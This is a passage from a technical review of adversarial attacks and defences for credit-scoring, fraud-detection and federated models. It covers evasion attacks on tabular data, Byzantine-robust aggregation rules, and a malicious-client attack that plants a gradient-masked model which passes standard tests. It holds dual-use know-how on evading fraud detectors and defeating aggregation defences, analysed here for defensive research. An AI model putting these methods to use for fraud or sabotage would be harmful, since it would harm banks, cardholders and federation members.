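|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 19.2% | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 58.8% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0% | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool made its changes in less important fields, which reduced its success somewhat. The team estimated each field's importance from its correlation with the outcome, dropped unordered categories and treated whole numbers as continuous. On the Australian data, the average weighted change was about four times the distance to the nearest real record, so many of the altered applications might have looked odd, but no analyst examined them.

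*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) later used several measures to compare how noticeable the changes made by five attacks were. The three attacks that minimise the change did better overall than FGSM and PGD, which work within a fixed budget, but LowProFool did worst of those three.

### Tree models and a test on a live system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony attacked a tree model using only its outputs, without the gradients that Ballet and colleagues needed. They trained the model on the German Credit data, which contain 700 accepted and 300 rejected loan applications, and treated the rejected ones as frauds. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.192. It caught 82 of the bad applications in the test set, or 91%, and the team tried to get those 82 accepted.

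Researchers adapted three image attacks to records. Two of them, Boundary and HopSkipJump, start from a record that the model accepts and move it closer to the attacker's original record while keeping it accepted. The third, ZOO, estimates a gradient from how the model's score changes when the record is altered.

Without adaptation, all three attacks failed on every application. The standard code assumed a threshold of 0.5 and stopped once the score fell below it, but the model's threshold was lower, so it still flagged the record. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, but 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible, such as a yes/no field with a value between 0 and 1. Correcting such values during the search removed the problem and left the success rate at 100%.

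The team then assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields, and penalised changes to those. The number of checked fields that Boundary altered across all its attacks fell from 592 to 214. Finally, they froze four fields that an applicant could not easily change, including age and credit history. Boundary now altered 228 checked fields, and every attack still succeeded. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

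Cartella and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, on a fraud detection system in commercial use that they did not name. They used a substitute model to create altered transactions and submitted 44 of them to the real system. It scored 35 of them as less risky than the originals and accepted 6 (13.6%) without human review. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 6% to 27%.

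The drop from 100% to 13.6% fits the pattern in medical imaging, where attackers usually did better with the model itself than with a substitute. But the two experiments used different data and systems, so the gap does not isolate the effect of access to the model. A 13.6% success rate might still be enough for a fraudster with many stolen cards.

### Fields that the bank computes

A fraud model usually receives many fields that the bank derives from earlier transactions, such as the number of payments a card made in the past 24 hours. An attack that directly changes this count from 5 to 12 ignores the difficulty of making seven more payments within that period or moving them into it. Those payments would also alter other totals.

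In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai, changed only the raw fields and then updated the derived ones. For example, if a card's payments in the past hour total 1,200 and the attacker cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150. Changing a payment's time affects too many totals to recompute exactly during training, so they estimated the effects with lookup tables and auxiliary models.

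They also replaced the usual norm with a budget based on interviews with fraud experts. The maximum costs of the possible changes add up to 100:

| Change by the fraudster | Cost |
|---|---|
| Disguise the network connection | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Shift the time by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Reset the card's identifier, which clears its history | 33 |
| Switch to a completely different card | 49 |

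The values are illustrative, but a budget in these units is much easier to interpret than an $\epsilon$. For instance, a fraudster with a budget of 30 can change the amount but cannot obtain a new card.

The team tested a tree model on about 34 million card payments made without the physical card, mostly online. They assumed the attacker could see the model's score for each attempt, which reveals more than an ordinary refusal. Even random search, with 500 attempts per budget setting, succeeded on 20% to 80% of frauds, depending on the budget. Resetting or switching the card was especially effective. A greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single change that lowers the score most, did better than random search at nearly every budget.

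*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on fraud models using a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. To protect customers, the data's publishers had replaced every field except time and amount with 28 derived fields, each a statistical blend of the originals. An FGSM attack with a budget of 2.2 cut the share of frauds caught by a logistic regression from 92% to 56%. A random forest, a type of tree model, trained on the same data also missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds that the logistic regression missed.

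The second result suggests that an attacker can attack a tree model through a substitute that has gradients. But the attack moved each of the 28 blends by 2.2 independently, which may produce values that no real payment could have. Recall also stopped falling at budgets above 2.2. In a logistic regression, a larger step in the right direction always lowers the score further, so the plateau probably reflects a limit of the attack code rather than resistance in the model.

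Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible, but only 28 enforced relationships between fields and only 11 considered whether the records would look plausible. Only five focused on finance.

### Adversarial training for tables

Melo and colleagues used their attack for adversarial training. They searched for attacks on 5% of the frauds in the training data, added the altered records, updated the model and repeated the process. Moderate attacks lowered the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones lowered it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%.

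A model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets, so the bank must guess how much its fraudsters are willing to spend. The defence was also tested against much the same kind of attack it was trained on. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) examined that issue with three types of model for peer-to-peer loans. Training on gradient-based attacks gave strong protection against attacks of the same kind, and the larger models lost little performance on clean data. However, a fraudster has no reason to use the kind of attack the model was trained on.

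Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 19 of the 53 studies they reviewed had tested attacks against any defence, and 15 of those had tested just one defence.

### What the errors cost

When a fraud model misses a fraudulent payment, the bank, the merchant or the cardholder loses the money. The cost of a misjudged loan depends on the credit model's ranking and calibration. AUC measures ranking, which is whether risky borrowers score higher than safe ones. If the model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 5% default.

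Lenders use the predicted risk of default to calculate expected loss. A loan of 10,000 with a 5% risk of default has an expected loss of 300 if the lender would lose 60% of the money after a default. If the applicant's false entries lower the predicted risk to 2%, the lender expects to lose 120 and may charge too little interest. If many applicants misstate their entries in the same way, the ranking of applicants by risk could stay almost the same while the lender underestimates its losses on all of them.

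*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) assessed both properties along with the financial effects. Modest changes to the inputs caused statistically significant drops in AUC and increases in expected loss, and shifted estimates of the worst losses a lender might face. Explanations of the model's decisions often became unstable before the main performance figures changed, so a bank might be able to use this instability as an early warning. Adversarial training and the other defences reduced many of these effects but did not eliminate them.

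Honest customers also suffer when a model wrongly flags their payments. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments, the undefended model of Melo and colleagues caught 58% of frauds. Frauds made up 1.2% of their sample, so in a million such payments the model would catch about 7,000 of 12,000 frauds and flag about 9,900 honest payments. In real use, it would flag more honest payments for each fraud caught, because the team had kept every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others.

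Only 42.5% of the applications flagged by Cartella and colleagues' credit model were bad, so in catching 82 bad applications it also flagged about 111 of the 210 good ones. A bank that responds to attacks by lowering its threshold for flagging applications will refuse even more honest people.

Automation multiplies these errors. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey that sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's output often triggers the next step, such as blocking a payment or approving credit, with little human oversight. A fraudster who finds a pattern that gets past the model can repeat it until somebody notices. If the bank then retrains the model on payments it wrongly recorded as honest, the model may learn to accept the pattern.

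The size of these losses is mostly unknown. Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one study, on credit scoring, that measured an attack's success by how much money the bank lost.

### A stronger motive than in medicine

In medicine, Finlayson and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to become worthwhile only after insurers had blocked simpler frauds. Financial fraud detection has already reached that stage. Cartella and colleagues describe fraudsters as constantly developing new ways to fool detection systems, which forces banks to keep retraining their models. Fraudsters profit directly when they succeed, and they also learn from attempts that are refused.

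Fraudsters do not need gradients to evade a fraud model. Melo and colleagues built their attack from ordinary fraud techniques, namely changing the amount, hiding the connection's location and switching cards. An optimiser would mainly help a fraudster find the cheapest combination with fewer failed attempts. However, Cartella, Melo, Fok and their colleagues all ran the attacks themselves and did not document a criminal using such a tool.

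### What carries over to federated models

Ballet, Cartella, Melo, Fok and their colleagues did not use federated training in their experiments. Zeng and colleagues list federated learning only under poisoning in their table of attack types. Conclusions about evasion of federated fraud models therefore have to be inferred from models trained in one place.

Melo and colleagues note that a real attacker can try only a limited number of times before the bank becomes suspicious. This suggests that an insider with a copy of the global model could avoid suspicion by running the whole search in private and submitting only the payment that works. A bank has little reason to defraud its partners, so the more likely culprits are a dishonest employee or a thief who steals the model from the member with the weakest security.

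Even then, the insider may not have everything the attack needs. Each bank may set its own threshold, and using the wrong one cut the success rate of Cartella and colleagues' attack to zero. The insider could compensate by aiming for a much lower score, as they proposed for their own future attacks. It is harder to make up for missing the histories of another bank's customers, since the derived fields depend on them. If the members hold different facts about the same customers, an insider may not even have the whole model.

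Federation may also change which models banks use. FedAvg cannot average separately grown decision trees, because their parameters do not correspond. Banks that keep tree models need another method of joint training. Those that switch to neural networks to use FedAvg give every insider a model whose gradients can guide an attack.

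## The first federated adversarial training, 2020

In 2019, Avent and colleagues doubted that adversarial training would carry over easily to federated learning. In 2020, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues from IBM Research and Imperial College London tried it in *FAT*, to their knowledge the first study of federated adversarial training. They used small images of handwriting, clothes and everyday objects rather than medical scans or financial transactions. They also measured how much dishonest members can weaken a federation's resistance to evasion.

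### The protocol

The method changes only what each client does with its own data. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the global model, with parameters $\theta$, to the participating clients.
2. Each client draws a batch of $N$ samples from its own data.
3. The client runs PGD against its copy of the model to alter $K$ of these samples, and leaves the rest as they are.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss on the mixed batch, with the correct labels throughout, and updates its copy.
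5. After an agreed number of batches, it sends its update to the server.
6. The server averages the updates, and the result becomes the next global model.

The gradient in step 4 is:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right) + \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} \nabla_\theta L\left(\theta, x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\right)$$

With $K/N = 0$ this is ordinary FedAvg, and with $K/N = 1$ each client trains only on altered samples, as Mądry and colleagues did. The altered samples never leave the client, which protects privacy but also prevents the server from checking whether a client made any.

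If a client alters half of each batch with 40 PGD steps, each batch takes about 21 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

### A test with 51 equal clients

The first experiment gave 51 clients equal shares of a data set, and all of them took part in every round. Half of each batch was adversarial. Zizzo and colleagues compared the result with adversarial training on the same data in one place:

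| Data set | Budget | PGD steps | Robust accuracy, central | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, central | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 92.76% | 90.92% | 99.15% | 99.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 80.35% | 69.41% | 89.33% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 10 | 38.58% | 35.59% | 75.20% | 70.29% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small grayscale images of clothes. On the other two data sets, federation lowered robust accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The CIFAR10 model was weak to begin with, since Mądry and colleagues had reached about 46% to 50% with the same budget.

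These conditions were very favourable. In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs, clients sent an update after every batch, so their models had almost no time to drift apart. The 11-point loss on Fashion-MNIST is therefore surprising, and the paper does not explain it. Sending updates this often also gives up the saving in communication that FedAvg was invented to provide.

### A test with 3,500 writers

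For a more realistic test, Zizzo and colleagues turned to *LEAF* (2018), a collection of data sets for federated learning. One of these data sets, which they call FE-MNIST, groups handwritten digits and letters by writer. Each writer is a client with about 227 images on average. The clients' data are uneven because people's handwriting differs, whereas Zhao and colleagues had created unevenness artificially by splitting up the labels.

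Zizzo and colleagues used data from 3,500 writers, covering 62 classes of character. In each of 2,500 rounds, three clients made one pass over their data, so the average client took part only about twice. Avent and colleagues had warned that so few passes might not be enough for adversarial training.

With the usual $K/N$ of 0.5 or 1, training was unstable and never converged. It worked only when clients altered a tenth of each batch for the first 200 rounds and a larger share afterwards. Of the later shares they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9, the best was 0.8:

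| Training on FE-MNIST | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no adversarial training | 0% | 82.61% |
| Federated, $K/N$ of 0.1 and then 0.5 | 27.68% | 74.81% |
| Federated, $K/N$ of 0.1 and then 0.8 | 33.69% | 72.28% |
| Central adversarial training | 37.21% | 82.11% |

The paper concludes that federated robustness is comparable to that of central training, and the gap in robust accuracy is only 3.5 points. But the federated model lost 10 points of clean accuracy, while the centrally trained model's clean accuracy stayed close to that of plain FedAvg, so adversarial training alone did not cause most of the loss. Federation is the likely cause, although the central run also used a different optimiser. The instability was not specific to federation, since central training needed the same gentle start.

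Even 33.69% is too high an estimate of robust accuracy. When the team attacked the FE-MNIST models with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, robust accuracy dropped by a further 10 to 20%. If that means percentage points, as seems likely, the best federated model classified only about 14% to 24% of altered images correctly. The drop was larger than the team expected, and they had not found the reason.

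The method was also sensitive to its settings. Delaying the switch from round 200 to round 400 slowed convergence a lot, and so did using batches larger than 10 images. A researcher with all the data can find good settings by trial and error, but the team pointed out that this is not feasible in every federation. From 2021 onwards, researchers tried to make training on uneven data more stable.

Clients also benefited unequally. Those with higher clean accuracy tended to have higher robust accuracy, so a hospital where the global model already performs poorly might get the least protection.

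Neither experiment closely resembles a group of hospitals. The first had a plausible number of members but equal data, and the second had uneven data but thousands of members with a couple of hundred images each.

### How a server discards suspect updates

The discussion so far has assumed that every client is honest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest client can set a plain average to any value if it knows the other updates. In the earlier example of three hospitals, the smallest one has a weight of 0.1 and the other two send parameter values of 1 and 0. The smallest hospital can make the global value 5 by sending 47, because 0.1 × 47 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 5.

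Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine", and they have proposed many replacements for the plain average. Zizzo and colleagues tested three, each of which assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one update and throws away the rest. It gives each update $V_i$ a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours:

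$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Krum selects the update with the lowest score. It counts only near neighbours because attackers could otherwise send some extreme updates to shift the centre of the whole group, then place another update at that centre. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$.

Trimmed Mean treats each parameter separately. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed a version in which the server drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Zizzo and colleagues used a variant that averages the $n - 2f$ values closest to the median.

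Suppose seven hospitals send values for one parameter. Five honest ones send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, which average 1.16, and two malicious ones send 9. The plain average of all seven is 3.4. With $f = 2$, Krum picks 1.1, whose three nearest neighbours are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.3. Both versions of Trimmed Mean average 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 to get 1.3.

Because a real update has many parameters, a large change to one of them can pass for ordinary variation under Krum. A difference of 0.01 in each of a million parameters has the same squared distance, 100, as a difference of 10 in a single one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) addresses this with Bulyan, which combines the two rules. The server applies Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ updates, then applies a trimmed mean to each parameter of those. Bulyan needs at least $4f + 3$ clients, so seven hospitals could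 tolerate one malicious member but not two.

There is a limit to what any such rule can achieve. For a well-behaved class of loss functions, Yin and colleagues showed that the error in the learned parameters cannot shrink faster than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ clients hold $s$ samples each, and $\alpha$ is the malicious share. Recruiting more clients shrinks the second term but not the first, unless the newcomers also lower $\alpha$.

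These rules pose a more practical problem for hospitals, because Blanchard, Yin and their colleagues assumed that all honest clients draw their data from the same population. A children's hospital in a federation of general hospitals would send unusual updates every round, and a server might discard them as suspect. *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, called it nearly impossible to distinguish malicious clients from unusual but valuable ones when data are uneven. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) recommends filtering more cautiously in that case, which presumably also lets more malicious updates through.

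### What malicious clients did to robustness

Avent and colleagues had called the effect of training-time attacks on a model's vulnerability to evasion speculative and unexplored. Zizzo and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They again used 51 equal clients and let the attacker control as many as each aggregation rule is supposed to withstand, which is 24 for Krum and Trimmed Mean and 12 for Bulyan.

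They attacked Trimmed Mean and Bulyan with an existing method that hides malicious updates within the natural spread of honest ones. For each parameter, the malicious clients send the honest mean shifted by one or one and a half standard deviations. In the example with seven hospitals, the two attackers would send 0.84 instead of 9. Trimmed Mean would then give 1.0, below the honest average of 1.16, although none of the seven values looks odd. These small errors add up over many rounds.

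| Server's rule | Malicious clients | MNIST robust | MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST robust | Fashion-MNIST clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 90.92% | 99.09% | 69.41% | 88.67% |
| Trimmed Mean | 0 | 92.82% | 99.03% | 69.07% | 85.07% |
| Trimmed Mean | 24 | 46.20% | 93.98% | 50.54% | 70.02% |
| Bulyan | 0 | 92.71% | 99.06% | 69.97% | 88.94% |
| Bulyan | 12 | 79.01% | 96.57% | 60.09% | 78.09% |
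| Krum | 0 | 81.82% | 97.41% | 70.02% | 85.49% |

The MNIST results for Trimmed Mean are the most worrying. The attack halved robust accuracy but took only 5 points off clean accuracy, so monitoring only ordinary errors might not have revealed much. The robust accuracy of 46.20% was also the peak during training, and it fell quickly afterward.

Zizzo and colleagues concluded that only Bulyan offered meaningful protection. Bulyan performed best, but it faced only 12 attackers, half as many as Trimmed Mean, and they made smaller shifts. The table does not show how Trimmed Mean would have performed against 12.

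Even without an attacker, Krum lowered robust accuracy on MNIST by 9 points compared with plain averaging, perhaps because it uses only one client's update in each round and discards the other 50. It caused no such loss on Fashion-MNIST.

### A model that only looks robust

Krum adopts a single update in full, so an attacker who gets their update selected can plant a model of their own design. Zizzo and colleagues planted one that passes the usual robustness test but has almost no robustness. They used gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer point towards the inputs that would fool it.

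PGD relies entirely on the gradient to find adversarial inputs. A classifier turns raw scores into probabilities, and if the score for the right class is 100 higher than all the others, the computer rounds that class's probability to exactly 1. The loss is then 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes, so PGD has no direction to follow even though adversarial inputs still exist. An attacker can recover a usable direction by dividing all the scores by a constant before computing the gradient. This does not change the model's answers because the order of the scores stays the same.

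The malicious clients produced this effect with defensive distillation, an old defence that other researchers had already broken. They kept their updates close enough to the honest ones for Krum to accept. The robust accuracy of the resulting global model depended almost entirely on who was testing it:

| Attack used to test the model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Standard white-box PGD | 81.99% | 67.41% |
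| Black-box transfer from a substitute model | 12.64% | 33.74% |
| White-box attack with rescaled scores | 0.29% | 4.19% |

On MNIST, the apparent figure of 81.99% was almost the same as the 81.82% that an honest federation reached with Krum, so a server that tested the model with standard PGD would have approved it. The only visible clue was a drop in clean accuracy from 97.41% to 88.42%.

The same attack failed against Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, because averaging around the median removes the precise control over parameters that the attack requires. The attack may also depend on having many malicious clients. With 51 clients and $f = 24$, Krum compares each update with its 25 nearest neighbours. If all 24 attackers sent similar updates, 23 of each malicious update's neighbours would also be malicious. A single compromised hospital in a consortium would not have this advantage, and the paper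 did not test that case. The result is too pessimistic as a forecast for hospitals or banks, but it shows that a standard test can be wrong by 80 points.

### Testing a shared model for masking

Gradient masking was a familiar problem outside federated learning, where it usually arose by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training with PGD, also among the nine, showed no sign of masking.

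They also listed symptoms of masking. It is likely if one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial inputs that gradient attacks missed. Another symptom is an attack that gains nothing from a larger budget, or that fails on some inputs even with an unlimited one. It is also suspicious if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. The model planted through Krum had this last symptom. Its robust accuracy was 81.99% under white-box PGD but 12.64% under transfer, so a single transfer attack would have exposed it.

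Passing all these checks is weaker evidence than failing one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes them even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), masking was still one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. A consortium therefore needs a tester who studies how its model was trained and designs attacks to match. If the model comes from an untrusted client, these include attacks on weaknesses that nobody in the consortium knowingly introduced.

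Such tests need labelled data, which a federated server normally lacks. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the researchers behind the Krum study, assumed that the server had a held-out set of images for checking every new model. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumed an honest server with trustworthy data of its own. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* advises using one such check on uneven data only if the server's data resemble the data the model will be used on. A public set of X-rays from one make of scanner would be a poor test of how well a model works at a hospital with another make.

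The members are better placed to test the model, because each has both the model and suitable data. A dishonest member could report a false result, but a model as weak as the one planted through Krum would probably fail at every honest hospital that tried attacks beyond standard PGD. Research on this combination of threats has been slow. Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025) noted in *Lorica* that most work on federated adversarial training still assumed honest clients.

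## Adapting adversarial training to uneven data and limited hardware, 2021 onwards

In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues struggled to keep federated adversarial training stable when clients held different kinds of data. From 2021, other researchers looked for the cause and changed the training method to address it. Some also tried to protect clients whose computers are too slow or have too little memory to train on adversarial inputs.

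### Why uneven data does more damage

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, compared ordinary and adversarial training with five clients. For the even split, they gave every client a random share of the data. For the uneven split of CIFAR-10, each client got 92% of the images in two classes and 2% of the images in each of the other eight. They used 10-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits. The accuracies on even and then uneven data were:

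| Network and data | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 87% → 78.5% | 74.5% → 67% | 42% → 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 90% → 86% | 75% → 68.5% | 44% → 36% |
| Small network, EMNIST | 86.5% → 82.5% | 84% → 84% | 72% → 58% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that uneven data lower both clean and robust accuracy much more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Their figures support this for robust accuracy, which fell by 14% to 19% in relative terms, compared with 4% to 10% for the clean accuracy of ordinary models. The claim is weaker for clean accuracy, since only VGG-9 lost more of it under adversarial training.

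One proposed explanation is that clients start each round with the same model but soon produce different adversarial inputs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) exploits the weaknesses of the model it runs on, and each client's copy is already biased towards the classes common in its own data. Training on these inputs makes the copies differ even more before the server averages them.

A simple example with two hospitals shows one way this can happen. Suppose a blood test averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Each hospital's model calls a patient sick if the result is above a threshold $t$. If a share $p$ of the hospital's patients are sick, the threshold with the fewest errors is:

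$$t = 1 + \frac{1}{2 - 2\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change an attacker can make to the result, and it is 0 in ordinary training. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can raise the healthy average to 0.5 and lower the sick average to 1.5. The two groups are then harder to tell apart, so the model relies more on how common the disease is. The table gives the thresholds for two hospitals with equal numbers of patients:

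| Training | Screening clinic, 10% sick | Specialist centre, 50% sick | Average of the two | Best for all patients together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
| Adversarial | 3.20 | 1.00 | 2.10 | 1.85 |

Adversarial training doubles the distance between the hospitals' thresholds, and the error from averaging them rises from 0.13 to 0.25. After adversarial training, the screening clinic's local model would miss 88% of sick patients even without an attack, compared with 54% after ordinary training. A real network has many inputs, so the alterations could also point in different directions at the two hospitals.

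Two teams measured this drift in real networks. Shah and colleagues compared what the layers of two clients' networks responded to, and found that the networks were generally less alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in the layers near the output. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured the distance between each client's parameters and the average. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this distance grew as they raised the training budget from 1/255 to 4/255.

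A larger budget also raises the loss, which could make every client take bigger steps even if they all moved in the same direction. This objection applies less to the comparison of layers, which ignores differences of scale.

### Reducing local work during training

Making more passes over the data in each round reduces the number of communication rounds but gives each client's model more time to drift. When Shah and colleagues used one pass per round on CIFAR-10, adversarial training needed about 800 rounds, compared with 300 for ordinary training. With more passes per round, robust accuracy rose much faster at first but fell later in training.

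Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many passes and reduces the number over time:

$$E_t = E_0 \, \gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}$$

$E_t$ is the number of passes in round $t$, rounded to a whole number. One schedule started with $E_0 = 50$ passes and halved the number ($\gamma = 0.5$) every $F = 5$ rounds.

FedDynAT also adds a penalty to each client's loss, taken from an earlier method called FedCurv:

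$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} (\theta - \theta_j)^{\top} \, \text{diag}(I_j) \, (\theta - \theta_j)$$

The first term is client $k$'s own loss. The second penalizes moving away from the parameters $\theta_j$ that the other clients reached in the previous round. $I_j$ estimates how much each parameter matters for client $j$'s data, so changes to important parameters incur a larger penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

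After 50 rounds with five clients on the uneven CIFAR-10 data, the Network-in-Network model had these accuracies:

| Passes per round | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | 67.1% | 27.8% |
| Fixed | Yes | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Falling | No | 66.5% | 34.8% |
| Falling | Yes | 66.6% | 35.3% |

The schedule produces almost all of the gain. When the number of passes falls over time, the penalty adds only half a point. The comparison also somewhat favours FedDynAT, because the researchers chose the fixed number of passes that gave the best clean accuracy rather than the best robust accuracy. After 100 rounds, plain averaging with a fixed number of passes reached 35.0%, and FedDynAT reached 35.9%.

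FedDynAT mainly saves communication. It took 100 rounds to reach roughly the same accuracy that training with one pass per round reached in 800. It did not restore robust accuracy on uneven data to the 42% achieved on the even split. It also reduces computation less than it reduces rounds, because the schedule described above requires roughly 480 passes in its first 25 rounds, compared with 800 in total for the slower run.

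### Sharing images between clients

*Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes EFAT, a method that trains each client on attacks against other clients' models as well as its own. The server trains a starting model on public data and gives each client part of that data. Each client alters its public images to fool its own model and exchanges the altered images with the other clients. Each client's training loss is the sum of the errors on its private images, its own altered public images and those it received.

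The first test used five sets of digits that look different, such as handwriting and photographed house numbers. Four clients each trained on one set. An attacker trained a separate model on the fifth and used it to make adversarial inputs with a budget of 0.3. Averaged over the five choices of attacker, robust accuracy rose from 63% with basic federated adversarial training to 77% with EFAT. A version that trained on the same public images without altering them reached 73%, so most of the gain on digits came from the extra public data.

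On CIFAR-10, the altered images mattered more. With a budget of 16/255, a 10% share of public data and the most uneven split, EFAT raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 59.8% to 68.4%. The version without altered images reached only 42.2%. But the basic method had the same clean accuracy, about 73%, on the even and the most uneven splits, so this test is weak evidence on whether EFAT repairs the damage from uneven data.

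EFAT has a more serious limitation for hospitals and banks. Luo and colleagues tested it only against black-box attacks, on the grounds that attackers do not normally know a model's parameters, but a dishonest member of a federation does know them.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training*, went further and gave the clients a shared pool of evenly mixed CIFAR-10 images. They reported that this raised clean accuracy to 85.0% and robust accuracy against PGD from 59% to 67%. Without sharing, clean accuracy was 57.8% when each client held two classes and 66.2% when the data were even. Because 85.0% is so far above 66.2%, the pool must have done more than balance the classes, or the experiments differed in some other way. The team also added random noise to the images during testing, which can cause gradient masking. Hospitals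 would need a suitable public dataset in place of this pool, as they would with the one used by Zhao and colleagues.

### Correcting for rare classes

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CalFAT*, traced the problem to the standard loss, which teaches each client's model how common each class is in that client's data. They added a correction to the loss:

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f^{y}(x_{\text{adv}}) + \log \pi^{y}\right)}{\sum_{l} \exp\left(f^{l}(x_{\text{adv}}) + \log \pi^{l}\right)}$$

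Here $f^{l}$ is the network's raw score for class $l$, $y$ is the correct class, and $\pi^{l}$ is the share of the client's examples in class $l$, plus a small constant. CalFAT applies a similar correction when it makes the adversarial inputs.

At the screening clinic, 10% of patients are sick, so the correction adds −2.30 to the raw score for "sick" and −0.11 to the score for "healthy". To give a sick patient a probability above 50%, the network must score "sick" at least 2.2 higher than "healthy" before the correction. Because the correction already accounts for how rare the disease is, the network can learn just the signs of sickness. Both hospitals in the example would then learn the same threshold of 1.00, and averaging their models would do no harm.

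This works only if a class looks the same at every client. That assumption fails when two hospitals have different scanners or patient populations, and Chen and colleagues left such cases to future work.

The shared model also treats all classes as equally common. This suits CIFAR-10, whose test set has the same number of images in every class. But a screening clinic that used a threshold of 1.00 would wrongly flag 16% of its healthy patients unless it put its own disease rate back into the calculation.

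For their main tests, Chen and colleagues split the data so that most clients had many examples of a few classes and hardly any of the others. Adding their corrected loss to plain federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 47.0% to 63.9%, and robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 26.7% to 30.7%. An existing correction for rare classes, designed for ordinary training, raised the same baseline figures to 59.8% and 28.8%.

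### Giving more weight to clients with a low loss

Zhu and colleagues left the clients' losses alone and changed how the server combines their models. In their method, SFAT, each client reports its loss on adversarial inputs. The server multiplies this loss by the client's share of the data and ranks the clients by the result. It then increases the weight of the lowest-ranked clients by a factor of

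$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1/11$, a value they used in several tests, the factor is 1.2. If there are five hospitals of equal size and the server selects one, that hospital's weight rises from 20% to 23.1%, and each of the others drops to 19.2%.

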